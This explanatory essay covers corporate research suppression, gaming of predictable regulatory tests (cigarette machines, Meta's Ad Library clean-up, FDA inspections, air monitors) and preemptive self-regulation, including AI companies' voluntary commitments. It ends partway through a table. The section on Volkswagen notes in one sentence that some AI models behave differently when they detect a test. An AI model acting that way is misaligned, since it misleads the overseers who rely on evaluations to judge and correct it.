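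### Meta's research on teenagers

No law made Facebook (now Meta) test whether its products harmed young people, so no regulator holds a complete list of its studies. Most of what outsiders know about those studies comes from leaks and lawsuits.

In March 2021 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research had shown that social apps could benefit people's mental health. That August, two senators asked the company for its own research on the subject. The company replied without handing over any studies, saying that it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion and knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much.

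A month later the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to other slides, some teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Haugen testified to the Senate that October.

Facebook responded that the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who had already reported body image issues. If, for illustration, 40% of girls had reported them, the figure would be about 13% of all girls. Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, added that the survey covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on 11 of them, girls with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Facebook also said that some of the figures came from very small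 groups and that people's own impressions can't establish cause.

These are good reasons to read the slides carefully, and newspapers often left out which girls the figure described. But the 11 favourable results have the same weakness, because they also rely on self-reports. Facebook could have published the studies with the same caveats before the leak, and the senators had asked for this research only weeks earlier.

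### The deactivation study and virtual reality

A stronger study of cause and effect became public in November 2025 through filings by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. In 2020, in a project called Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effects of not using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project and did not publish the findings.

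The filings allege that Meta told its staff that an "existing media narrative" had influenced the results. One researcher disagreed in private, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that another employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's behaviour. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A company that gives this answer puts itself among Dye's firms with no evidence, for which silence is the safest choice.

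Legal Reader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot whose design had failed. He said that Meta had built it to overcome expectation effects, and that it dropped the larger study because the pilot had not done so. These effects are a real difficulty. People who believe that Facebook makes them unhappy may report feeling better after giving it up only because they expect to, and researchers can't hide from participants that they have stopped using it.

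That is a reason to distrust the size of the effect, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. In the same year, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott published an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. It found a small improvement in their well-being, and its participants also knew what they had given up. The best evidence about Meta's motive would be how it treated a pilot with the same flaw and a flattering result. If Meta had abandoned that one too, Stone's explanation would be convincing, but no such comparison is public. A company that stops only the pilots that look bad will end up with mostly reassuring studies, and it can truthfully say that it never hid a finished one.

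In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the team to delete the recording.

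Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, including some on the safety of young people. It also said privacy rules required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules could well explain why Meta had to erase a recording, but they would not have stopped it from keeping a note, with no identifying details, that adults were approaching young children. The two sides dispute whether Meta's staff were free to write such notes. The crime-fraud ruling on the advice of Meta's lawyers came a month after this testimony.

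### The trials of 2026

On successive days in March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found against Meta and a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict, disputing the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without caring about their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

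Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) lists up to $16.7 billion for the main lawsuit, $459 million for privacy claims, $75 million for legal fees and, in a separate deal, up to $1 billion for Texas. Meta will owe some of the money only if other social media companies make similar changes and payments. It denied the allegations and did not admit liability. In October it settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

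None of these outcomes shows whether Meta suppressed research. The Los Angeles jury judged how Meta had designed its products, and companies settle for many reasons, including fear of an unpredictable jury. But the research was clearly useful to Meta's opponents. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., accused Meta of calling its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will check that Meta keeps its promises, and a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. Meta can't cancel the foundation's studies as easily as it ended Mercury.

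### Does disclosure punish firms that study harm?

If Facebook had never surveyed teenage girls, Haugen would have had no slides about them to copy. Managers at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

Let h be the chance that a study finds harm, r the chance that the finding reaches an opponent, and D the liability it adds. Let B be what the study is worth to the firm, on average, in safer products and reassuring results that it can publish. A firm that cares only about money runs the study if

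B > h × r × D.

Suppose a study has a 30% chance of finding harm, the finding would add $1 billion in damages if opponents obtained it, and the study is worth $100 million to the firm. If opponents have a one-in-five chance of obtaining the finding, the study's expected legal cost is $60 million and the firm goes ahead. If better investigators raise that chance to four in five, the expected cost is $240 million and the firm cancels the study. Better detection can therefore discourage a firm from creating a document, even though it also discourages the firm from hiding one it already has.

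There is some evidence that firms restrict research on harm when they fear legal consequences. Documents that whistleblowers gave Congress in 2025 indicate that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, allowing staff to involve lawyers and encouraging them to describe findings more vaguely. Meta denies that it meant to suppress research. Fear of lawsuits had a similar effect on the cigarette makers, whose lawyers controlled much of the industry's science. Neither case shows how much research would have gone ahead without the legal threat.

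However, American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a danger it should have known about, even if it never looked for it. YouTube lost in Los Angeles alongside Meta, and TikTok and Snap settled with the same plaintiff before the trial, although the public had seen much less of their internal research than of Meta's. Proof that managers knew of a danger usually increases the damages, so a firm that did the research still has more to lose.

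The worry is much weaker where research is compulsory. Drug companies could not respond to the 2007 law by giving up trials, because they can't sell a new medicine without them. The FDA also orders some companies to carry out further studies after approval. Companies completed these for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, searched the agency's records and found that many such studies of drugs and devices were late or overdue. Both findings can be true, because a company can finish a study years after its deadline. Until it does, it can keep selling the product and truthfully say it has no result.

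When research is optional, the formula leaves two ways to restore a firm's incentive to study. The law can penalize the firm for not studying. In the example, where four in five findings become public, a penalty of more than $140 million would make the study worthwhile again. Alternatively, the law can reduce the liability for a finding that the firm publishes promptly, in this case to below about $417 million.

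Prompt publication may already reduce liability somewhat. Much of the case against Meta, like the one against the cigarette makers, concerned the gap between what the company knew and what it told the public. A firm that published its bad results would still face claims from people its product had injured, but it would be much harder to accuse of deception. Few companies have voluntarily published unfavourable research, so there is little evidence on how juries would treat one that did.

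## Preparing for the inspector's test

Regulators who doubt a company's own research can collect their own evidence by testing a product in a laboratory, visiting a factory or searching a public database for illegal advertisements. They can't examine everything, so they measure a part and infer the rest. A company that can predict which part they will measure can improve that part and leave the rest alone. Economists link this problem to Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control.

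Suppose that fixing a problem everywhere costs C, and that the regulator tests a known share f of the company's activity. Fixing only that share costs about fC. With q and S again standing for the chance of being caught and the penalty, a company that cares only about money will fix the tested share alone when

fC + qS < C, or qS < (1 − f)C.

If a full fix costs $60 million and the regulator tests one day in six, a partial fix that works only on test days costs $10 million. The full fix is then worthwhile only if the expected penalty for the partial fix exceeds $50 million. Often there is no penalty, because the company has not hidden a document or told a lie.

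Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion, including penalties. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. Most preparation for a test is less blatant than Volkswagen's, and some of it does real good, which makes it harder to judge.

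### Low-tar cigarettes

In 1967 the FTC began publishing tar and nicotine figures for each brand of cigarette. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and technicians weighed the smoke particles caught on a pad. The agency explained that the test allowed a fair comparison between brands but did not measure what any particular person inhaled. Cigarette companies soon put the figures in their advertisements, and worried smokers switched to brands with low numbers.

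Manufacturers lowered the figures partly by changing the tobacco and the filter. They also punched tiny holes around the filter, so each puff drew in fresh air along with the smoke. In the brands with the lowest figures, air made up more than half of the puff. Faster-burning paper also lowered the figures, because a cigarette that burned down sooner received fewer of the machine's once-a-minute puffs.

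People don't smoke like the machine. They are addicted to nicotine, so if each puff contains less of it, they take bigger puffs or more of them. Their lips and fingers also cover some of the holes, which the machine's holder left open. Suppose air makes up half of each puff the machine takes from a ventilated cigarette. The machine then draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke per puff, compared with 35 from a cigarette without holes. A smoker who takes a 50-millilitre puff and covers enough holes to cut the air to a quarter gets 37.5 millilitres, slightly more than the machine draws from the cigarette without holes.

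The companies knew about this. In 1975 Philip Morris researchers compared how people smoked regular Marlboros and Marlboro Lights, and concluded that smokers "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake" with Lights. The company continued to sell Lights as a lower-tar cigarette. In 2006 David Hammond, a Canadian public health researcher, and his colleagues analysed British American Tobacco's internal research and concluded that the company had looked for designs that would give people far more smoke than the machine recorded. The same year, Judge Kessler found that the industry had marketed light cigarettes deceptively.

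The companies replied that the government had chosen the test and admitted its limits from the start. They also argued that many customers wanted a milder cigarette and that some of them did inhale less tar. The first point is a fair criticism of the FTC, but it does not excuse a company for advertising a figure its own research had shown to be misleading.

Rival companies exposed one design that went further than theirs. In the early 1980s, Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as having 1 milligram of tar. Air entered through grooves in the filter that a smoker's lips could squash shut but the testing machine's holder could not. Competitors complained, and the FTC decided that its own test understated what Barclay smokers inhaled. The competitors had the laboratories to find the trick and a commercial reason to report it, but no reason to complain about the ordinary filter holes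 they all used.

In 1983 Neal Benowitz, a doctor and nicotine researcher, and his colleagues published results from a second measure, the level of cotinine in smokers' blood. The body makes cotinine from nicotine, and they found that people who smoked low-yield brands did not take in less nicotine. Canada later required a harsher machine test, with 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and the holes blocked. The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the design changes had not clearly benefited public health. The FTC did not withdraw its backing for the original test until November 2008, 41 years after publishing the first results.

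### Scam advertisements in Japan

In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, many of which used fake celebrity endorsements. They checked on the problem by running keyword searches in the Ad Library, a searchable public database of the ads on Meta's platforms. In December 2025 Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response, in an article by Jeff Horwitz that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints.

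Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in its ad library, then searched for them repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 ads in the last week of the effort and none on its last four days. Reuters did not report how many the searches had found beforehand. The staff said they wanted to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

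A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not impose the rule. The documents don't prove that the clean-up was the reason, but Meta considered the method successful enough to use elsewhere, including in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Its staff built lists of keywords that regulators in each country might type. The company also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default and any ad appearing in a new search went through Meta's fraud checks again.

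Verifying advertisers would have cost far more. Meta estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to turn away advertisers who failed the check. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion a year. In places that required verification, Meta found in tests that it cut scam ads by as much as 29%. But Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue and moved the harm abroad.

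Stone, Meta's spokesman, said there was nothing misleading about the searches, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. He also said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

Each deletion stopped a real advertisement from reaching anyone, so Meta did not merely hide the ads. But the deletions do not show that scams fell by as much as the searches suggested. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and 500 of them contain words that officials search for. Deleting those 500 cuts scams by 5% but cuts the officials' count to zero. Stone's argument that a cleaner library means a cleaner platform would be sound if Meta had not known the search terms. Once staff used those terms to choose which ads to delete, officials could learn little from the results about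 the other 9,500.

The true proportion may have been much better than 5%. Criminals reuse the same famous names, so a list of popular searches could catch a large share of the scams. Meta could settle the question by publishing estimates of scam ads from random samples taken before and after the clean-up. Stone instead pointed to a 50% fall in users' reports of scams over the previous year. Reports are a useful second measure, but they depend on whether users think reporting is worthwhile. According to an estimate in a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of users' valid reports about scam messages, which could discourage people from reporting.

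Removal counts have a different weakness. Meta (2026) said it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The total can rise because Meta catches a larger share of scam ads or because there are more to catch. It also excludes scam ads that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

The European Commission has since looked at the wider problem. In December 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had been displayed billions of times in the EU. The Commission drew on outside evidence and complaints to national regulators as well as Meta's answers, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The findings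 are provisional and don't concern the Japanese searches, but they are a reason not to treat clean search results as evidence that a platform is free of scam ads.

Meta has meanwhile expanded advertiser verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024, according to the documents, and the company aims for 90% by the end of 2026. Taiwan built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, so its officials no longer depend on a search tool that Meta controls.

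### Announced and unannounced drug inspections

A company can prepare for a factory inspection if it knows the date. The FDA almost always inspects American drug plants without warning. But in December 2019 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA was announcing its foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead. FDA staff based in China and India sometimes arrived unannounced, but they did only 27% of the inspections in China and 10% of those in India.

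Twelve weeks is long enough to clean a laboratory, fill in missing records or shred incriminating ones, but rarely long enough to rebuild a faulty sterile room. An announced inspection therefore still catches faults that are slow to fix, but misses those that a company can correct or conceal for a few days. The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Inspectors may need visas, and they learn little if the plant is idle or the people who keep its records are away. The agency still announces some domestic inspections for the second reason.

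In 2014 the FDA's office in India began a pilot in which inspectors arrived with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban later reported that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious grade, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60% relative to its earlier level. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015.

The increase is consistent with advance notice having helped plants hide violations. But the FDA may also have sent better inspectors or chosen worse plants during the pilot than before it. By 2022 the agency was planning new trials of unannounced inspections. It also planned to test independent interpreters, because inspectors had often relied on translators supplied by the plant. The trials were under way by May 2024, according to the GAO. Pharma Manufacturing reported that the FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025.

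In May 2025, without waiting for a final evaluation, the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits to foreign plants and that its investigators would refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies. Its commissioner, Makary, called advance notice a double standard. The agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign companies often had weeks to prepare.

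The GAO, by contrast, had found that foreign and domestic drug plants had similar levels of deficiencies, most too minor to call for regulatory action, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA’s Foreign Mfg Inspections*. The results may differ because the FDA's figure also covers food and medical devices, and because the two agencies' data cover different years.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of notice. Foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways, and if notice helps companies hide problems, the foreign plants are worse than their record suggests. The FDA's announcement gave no separate violation rates for surprise and announced visits. A convincing test would randomly choose which foreign plants get advance notice. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% with reasonable confidence would take about 980 inspections, half of them announced. The FDA inspected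 621 foreign drug plants in fiscal 2023, so the trial would probably take more than a year.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

The best measurement of this kind of gaming comes from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether each county's air is clean enough. Fine-particle monitors are expensive to run because staff must collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. A site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled daily, so the EPA let many sites sample one day in six. It published each year's sampling dates in advance.

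Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013. He used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning, regardless of the EPA's calendar, and estimates particle levels from how particles scatter and absorb sunlight. The EPA's six-day monitoring cycle falls on different days of the week over time, so weekends and the weather can't easily explain a pattern that repeats every six days.

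Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it almost vanished after months of clean air. Counties that break the limits face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money, so they had the most to gain from a good reading when they were close to the limit.

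The error in the official record was smaller than the gap between monitored and unmonitored days, because the true average includes both. With a 1.6% gap, the monitors would understate average pollution by about 1.3%. With a 7% gap, a month the monitors recorded at 15 micrograms would have averaged about 15.9, if ground-level particles followed the same pattern as the satellite readings.

Several checks support Zou's interpretation. He found no gap at sites with daily monitors, or at more than 800 sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because the air got dirtier on the days that had been monitored. Polluters had apparently been reducing emissions on those days rather than postponing them to the next day.

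The study is less clear about who was responsible. Factories seldom see last month's readings, and many of them would have had to act together. Local governments do see the readings and can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue these warnings on monitored days, a difference of roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data. Those warnings can't explain the whole gap. The largest gaps also tended to be in areas with many wood-product makers, which often run below full capacity and can more easily slow down for a day.

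### What makes a test easy to game

| Test | What companies or officials could predict | Cheap way to improve the result | Measure outside their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette machine | Size and timing of each puff | Holes in the filter | Smokers' blood |
| Ad Library searches | Words that regulators typed | Deleting the ads that matched | The Commission's investigation in the EU |
| Foreign drug inspections | Date of the visit | Tidying the plant and its records | Surprise visits |
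| Air monitors | Dates for the whole year | Cutting pollution for a day | Satellite readings |

A test is easy to game when the company knows when it will happen or which part of its activity the regulator will sample, when it can fix that part cheaply without fixing the rest, and when nobody has a second measure to compare with the result. Each condition helps the company more when the others also hold. A plant gains little from knowing the date of an inspection if its sterile room needs rebuilding, and cigarette makers would have gained little from knowing the testing machine's puff size if filter holes had reduced smokers' intake as much as they reduced the machine's reading.

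Testing more often makes a test harder to predict, and so does choosing the dates at random. At sites that ran one day in three, Zou's gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although he still detected gaming at those far from a daily monitor. Random dates could achieve more with fewer samples. Suppose a factory keeps within its limit only one day in six. If it knows the test dates, it can pass 60 tests a year. If the regulator picks ten days at random and doesn't announce them, the factory's chance of passing all ten is (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. This calculation assumes that a single sample is enough to reveal a violation, which is more realistic for a chimney than for a city's air.

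Predictable tests have advantages too. Companies need to know what standard they must meet, and regulators can compare brands or years only if they test them in the same way. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would have been harder to administer. Surprise is also not enough if the inspector has a reason to be lenient, as an experiment with the pay of pollution auditors in India showed.

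A second measure can expose gaming even if it is much cruder than the official test. The satellite took one reading a day of the whole column of air above an area ten kilometres square, so it could not have replaced the EPA's monitors. It could still expose gaming because it also took readings on the other five days.

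## Self-regulation offered before rules arrive

Meta cleaned up its Japanese search results because it feared a binding rule. An industry that fears binding rules can also adopt milder ones of its own before the government acts. This is called preemptive self-regulation, whether the industry wants to prevent binding rules, delay them or shape them. The industry then decides who inspects it and which records it has to keep, which affects what an investigator can find years later.

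### How much an industry has to offer

Getting a new law passed takes effort from the public, because people have to learn about a problem, organise and lobby before politicians act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model on this observation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, firms move first, and if they voluntarily cut pollution until a law would add too little to justify a campaign, nobody campaigns.

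A simplified version shows how much they must offer. Let each unit of protection be worth v to the public, let a law bring X units, and let the campaign for it cost K. If firms have already volunteered s units, the public campaigns only when vX − K is greater than vs. Firms can therefore head off the law by offering

s = X − K/v.

If a law would bring 80 units of protection worth $10 million each to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public $300 million, the firms need to offer only 50 units to prevent the campaign. The public gets less protection than under the law but saves the cost of the campaign, so it is $500 million better off either way. The firms avoid providing the other 30 units and the expense of fighting the campaign. If the campaign cost more than $800 million, the firms could offer nothing, because the public would never start one. Maxwell and colleagues set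 out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the cost of influencing policy is included.

The favourable result depends on the public getting what it expects. If the firms promise 50 units and deliver 10, the public gets $100 million instead of the $500 million it could have had by campaigning.

The result also depends on who campaigns. Suppose half the benefit goes to people who can't organise, such as children. The law is then worth $400 million to the campaigners, or $100 million after they pay for the campaign, so the firms can satisfy them with 20 units. Those units are worth $200 million to everyone affected, $300 million less than the law would have been, net of the campaign's cost.

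A law also stays in force until someone repeals it, while a company can drop a voluntary promise once the public has lost interest. Campaigners would then have to start again. In these cases, self-regulation can leave people less protected for years than they would be under a law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. That fits the theory, although customers and employees there may also have cared more about pollution. Lyon suggested in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that firms may also cut pollution to save money, because some of it is waste.

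Experiments give more direct evidence that modest offers weaken demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials were told about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

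### The cigarette makers' promises

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan their response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. The meeting led to the "Frank Statement" of January 1954 and to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below its own offices, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

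The advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to a transcript headed *Jan. 4, 1954*. Its sponsors said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised research money, a respected scientist to lead the research, and a board of disinterested scientists to advise him.

The industry kept these pledges in form. It paid for the research, and the first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known cancer researcher. But the sponsors had not promised to publish the findings, warn customers or change their products if the research showed that cigarettes caused cancer. In 1972 Fred Panzer, an executive at the tobacco trade association, described the industry's approach over nearly twenty years as "a holding strategy", which included creating doubt about the claim that smoking harmed health without denying it.

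Nobody can isolate the advertisement's effect. Cigarette sales per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a record in 1963, but filters and heavy advertising also contributed to the recovery.

In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and the FTC soon proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements. In April the cigarette companies adopted an advertising code that barred them from aiming at people under 21 or making unproven health claims. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce it, with the power to fine a company up to $100,000. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packs and stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. The timing doesn't prove that the code influenced Congress, because many members represented tobacco-growing states and may have favored the industry anyway.

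Later versions of the code had neither an administrator nor fines. Internal documents also show that some marketing staff cared little about the age limit. A 1974 presentation to the board of R.J. Reynolds described smokers aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business".

From the 1980s, tobacco companies also ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking. In a 1991 paper, their trade association explained that the programmes helped it oppose restrictions on cigarette advertising by providing evidence that the industry was already acting. A company can want both fewer teenage smokers and fewer restrictions, so whether the programmes reduced youth smoking matters more than the motive given in the paper.

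In 2002 Matthew Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who had seen Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements were more open to smoking than those who had not. The foundation that ran a competing campaign funded the study. In 2006 Melanie Wakefield and colleagues compared pupils in places with different amounts of tobacco companies' anti-smoking advertising. They found that the advertisements aimed at young people had no overall benefit, and that older pupils exposed to more of the advertisements aimed at parents were more likely to smoke. Neither study assigned exposure at random, so the studies are better evidence that the programmes failed to help than that they did harm.

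### Chemicals, drug marketing and Instagram

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to follow a set of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. At first, no outsider checked whether they did. In a 2000 study of about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were not improving faster than non-members, and by some measures were improving more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

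One reason may be that companies with bad reputations gain the most from a badge. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join. If nobody checks, a company can get the benefit of the badge without the expense of earning it.

Drug companies have stronger codes. In Britain and Sweden, industry bodies rule on complaints about misleading promotion and charge the offenders. Anna Zetterqvist and colleagues counted 536 cases in Britain and 597 in Sweden between 2004 and 2012 in which the bodies found a breach, more than one a week in each country. The bodies do rule against their own members, but the rulings did not stop the conduct. The charges came to about 0.014% of the companies' annual sales in Britain and 0.005% in Sweden. At the British rate, a company with £1 billion in sales would have paid about £140,000.

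Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, the day before a committee of the US House of Representatives considered the Kids Online Safety Act. The accounts automatically limited who could contact teenagers and what they saw. The committee approved the bill anyway, but Congress did not pass it that session.

A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academics and child safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as Meta had described. Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact.

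Both claims could be true, because the testers asked whether each feature worked as Meta said and whether users could get around it, while Meta described average experience. A feature that a determined teenager can evade may still protect many others. But outsiders could repeat the tests to check the testers' published judgement on each feature, and only Meta could check the averages.

### When voluntary rules have worked

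The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other power companies, visit every plant and grade it. The institute presents the grades to the chief executives together, so a poorly run company has to face its peers. Low grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the institute with the power to close a plant.

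Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so the institute can't be credited with all of the improvement. The institute keeps most of its reports confidential, but secrecy did less damage here than in the tobacco industry because the inspectors came from outside the plant and the regulator could still inspect the plant itself.

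The power to expel members seems to help too. In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared environmental programmes run by four trade associations. Responsible Care attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, but the forest and paper industry's programme, which could expel members for breaking its rules, did not. There is also some evidence that outside audits help. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that requires an outside audit, cut their pollution faster than uncertified plants. Better-run plants may be more likely to seek certification, although the researchers tried to adjust for that.

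Most of the successes involved a credible threat of law, but firms that volunteer under an explicit threat may be less likely to keep their promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories that had told the EPA they would audit themselves. Factories under heavy inspection were more likely to follow through, while those with poor compliance records and those that had volunteered under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to. Frequent inspection may therefore matter more than the initial threat.

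### The AI promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By 2024 sixteen companies had signed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A low score can reflect inaction or just a lack of disclosure, and companies have good reason to keep security details private. But the commitment gives outsiders little assurance if they can't tell which explanation applies.

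These commitments did not prevent a binding rule. That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

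At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. A team at SaferAI, a French non-profit, then scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and none scored above 35%. The criteria are SaferAI's own and stricter than anything the companies had promised, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise.

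The Seoul promise did lead to law. In 2025 California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill. Because companies had already written frameworks, legislators could require them without inventing a new kind of document, and opponents found it harder to call the requirement impossible. Self-regulation can make a law easier to pass, whereas Maxwell and colleagues assume in their model that the difficulty of passing one is fixed.

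### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an agreement with six companies, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", also titled a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive circulated the draft before the lunch at which the others agreed to it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

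Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and said the AI companies involved would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no legal force, penalties or deadlines. A day later, news broke that the FTC would investigate AI companies over risks to consumers.

The table sets the accord beside the Frank Statement.

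| Subject | Promise in 1954 | Who checked it | Promise in 2026 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Put people's health above every other business consideration | Nobody | Develop the technology safely | Nobody outside the steps below |
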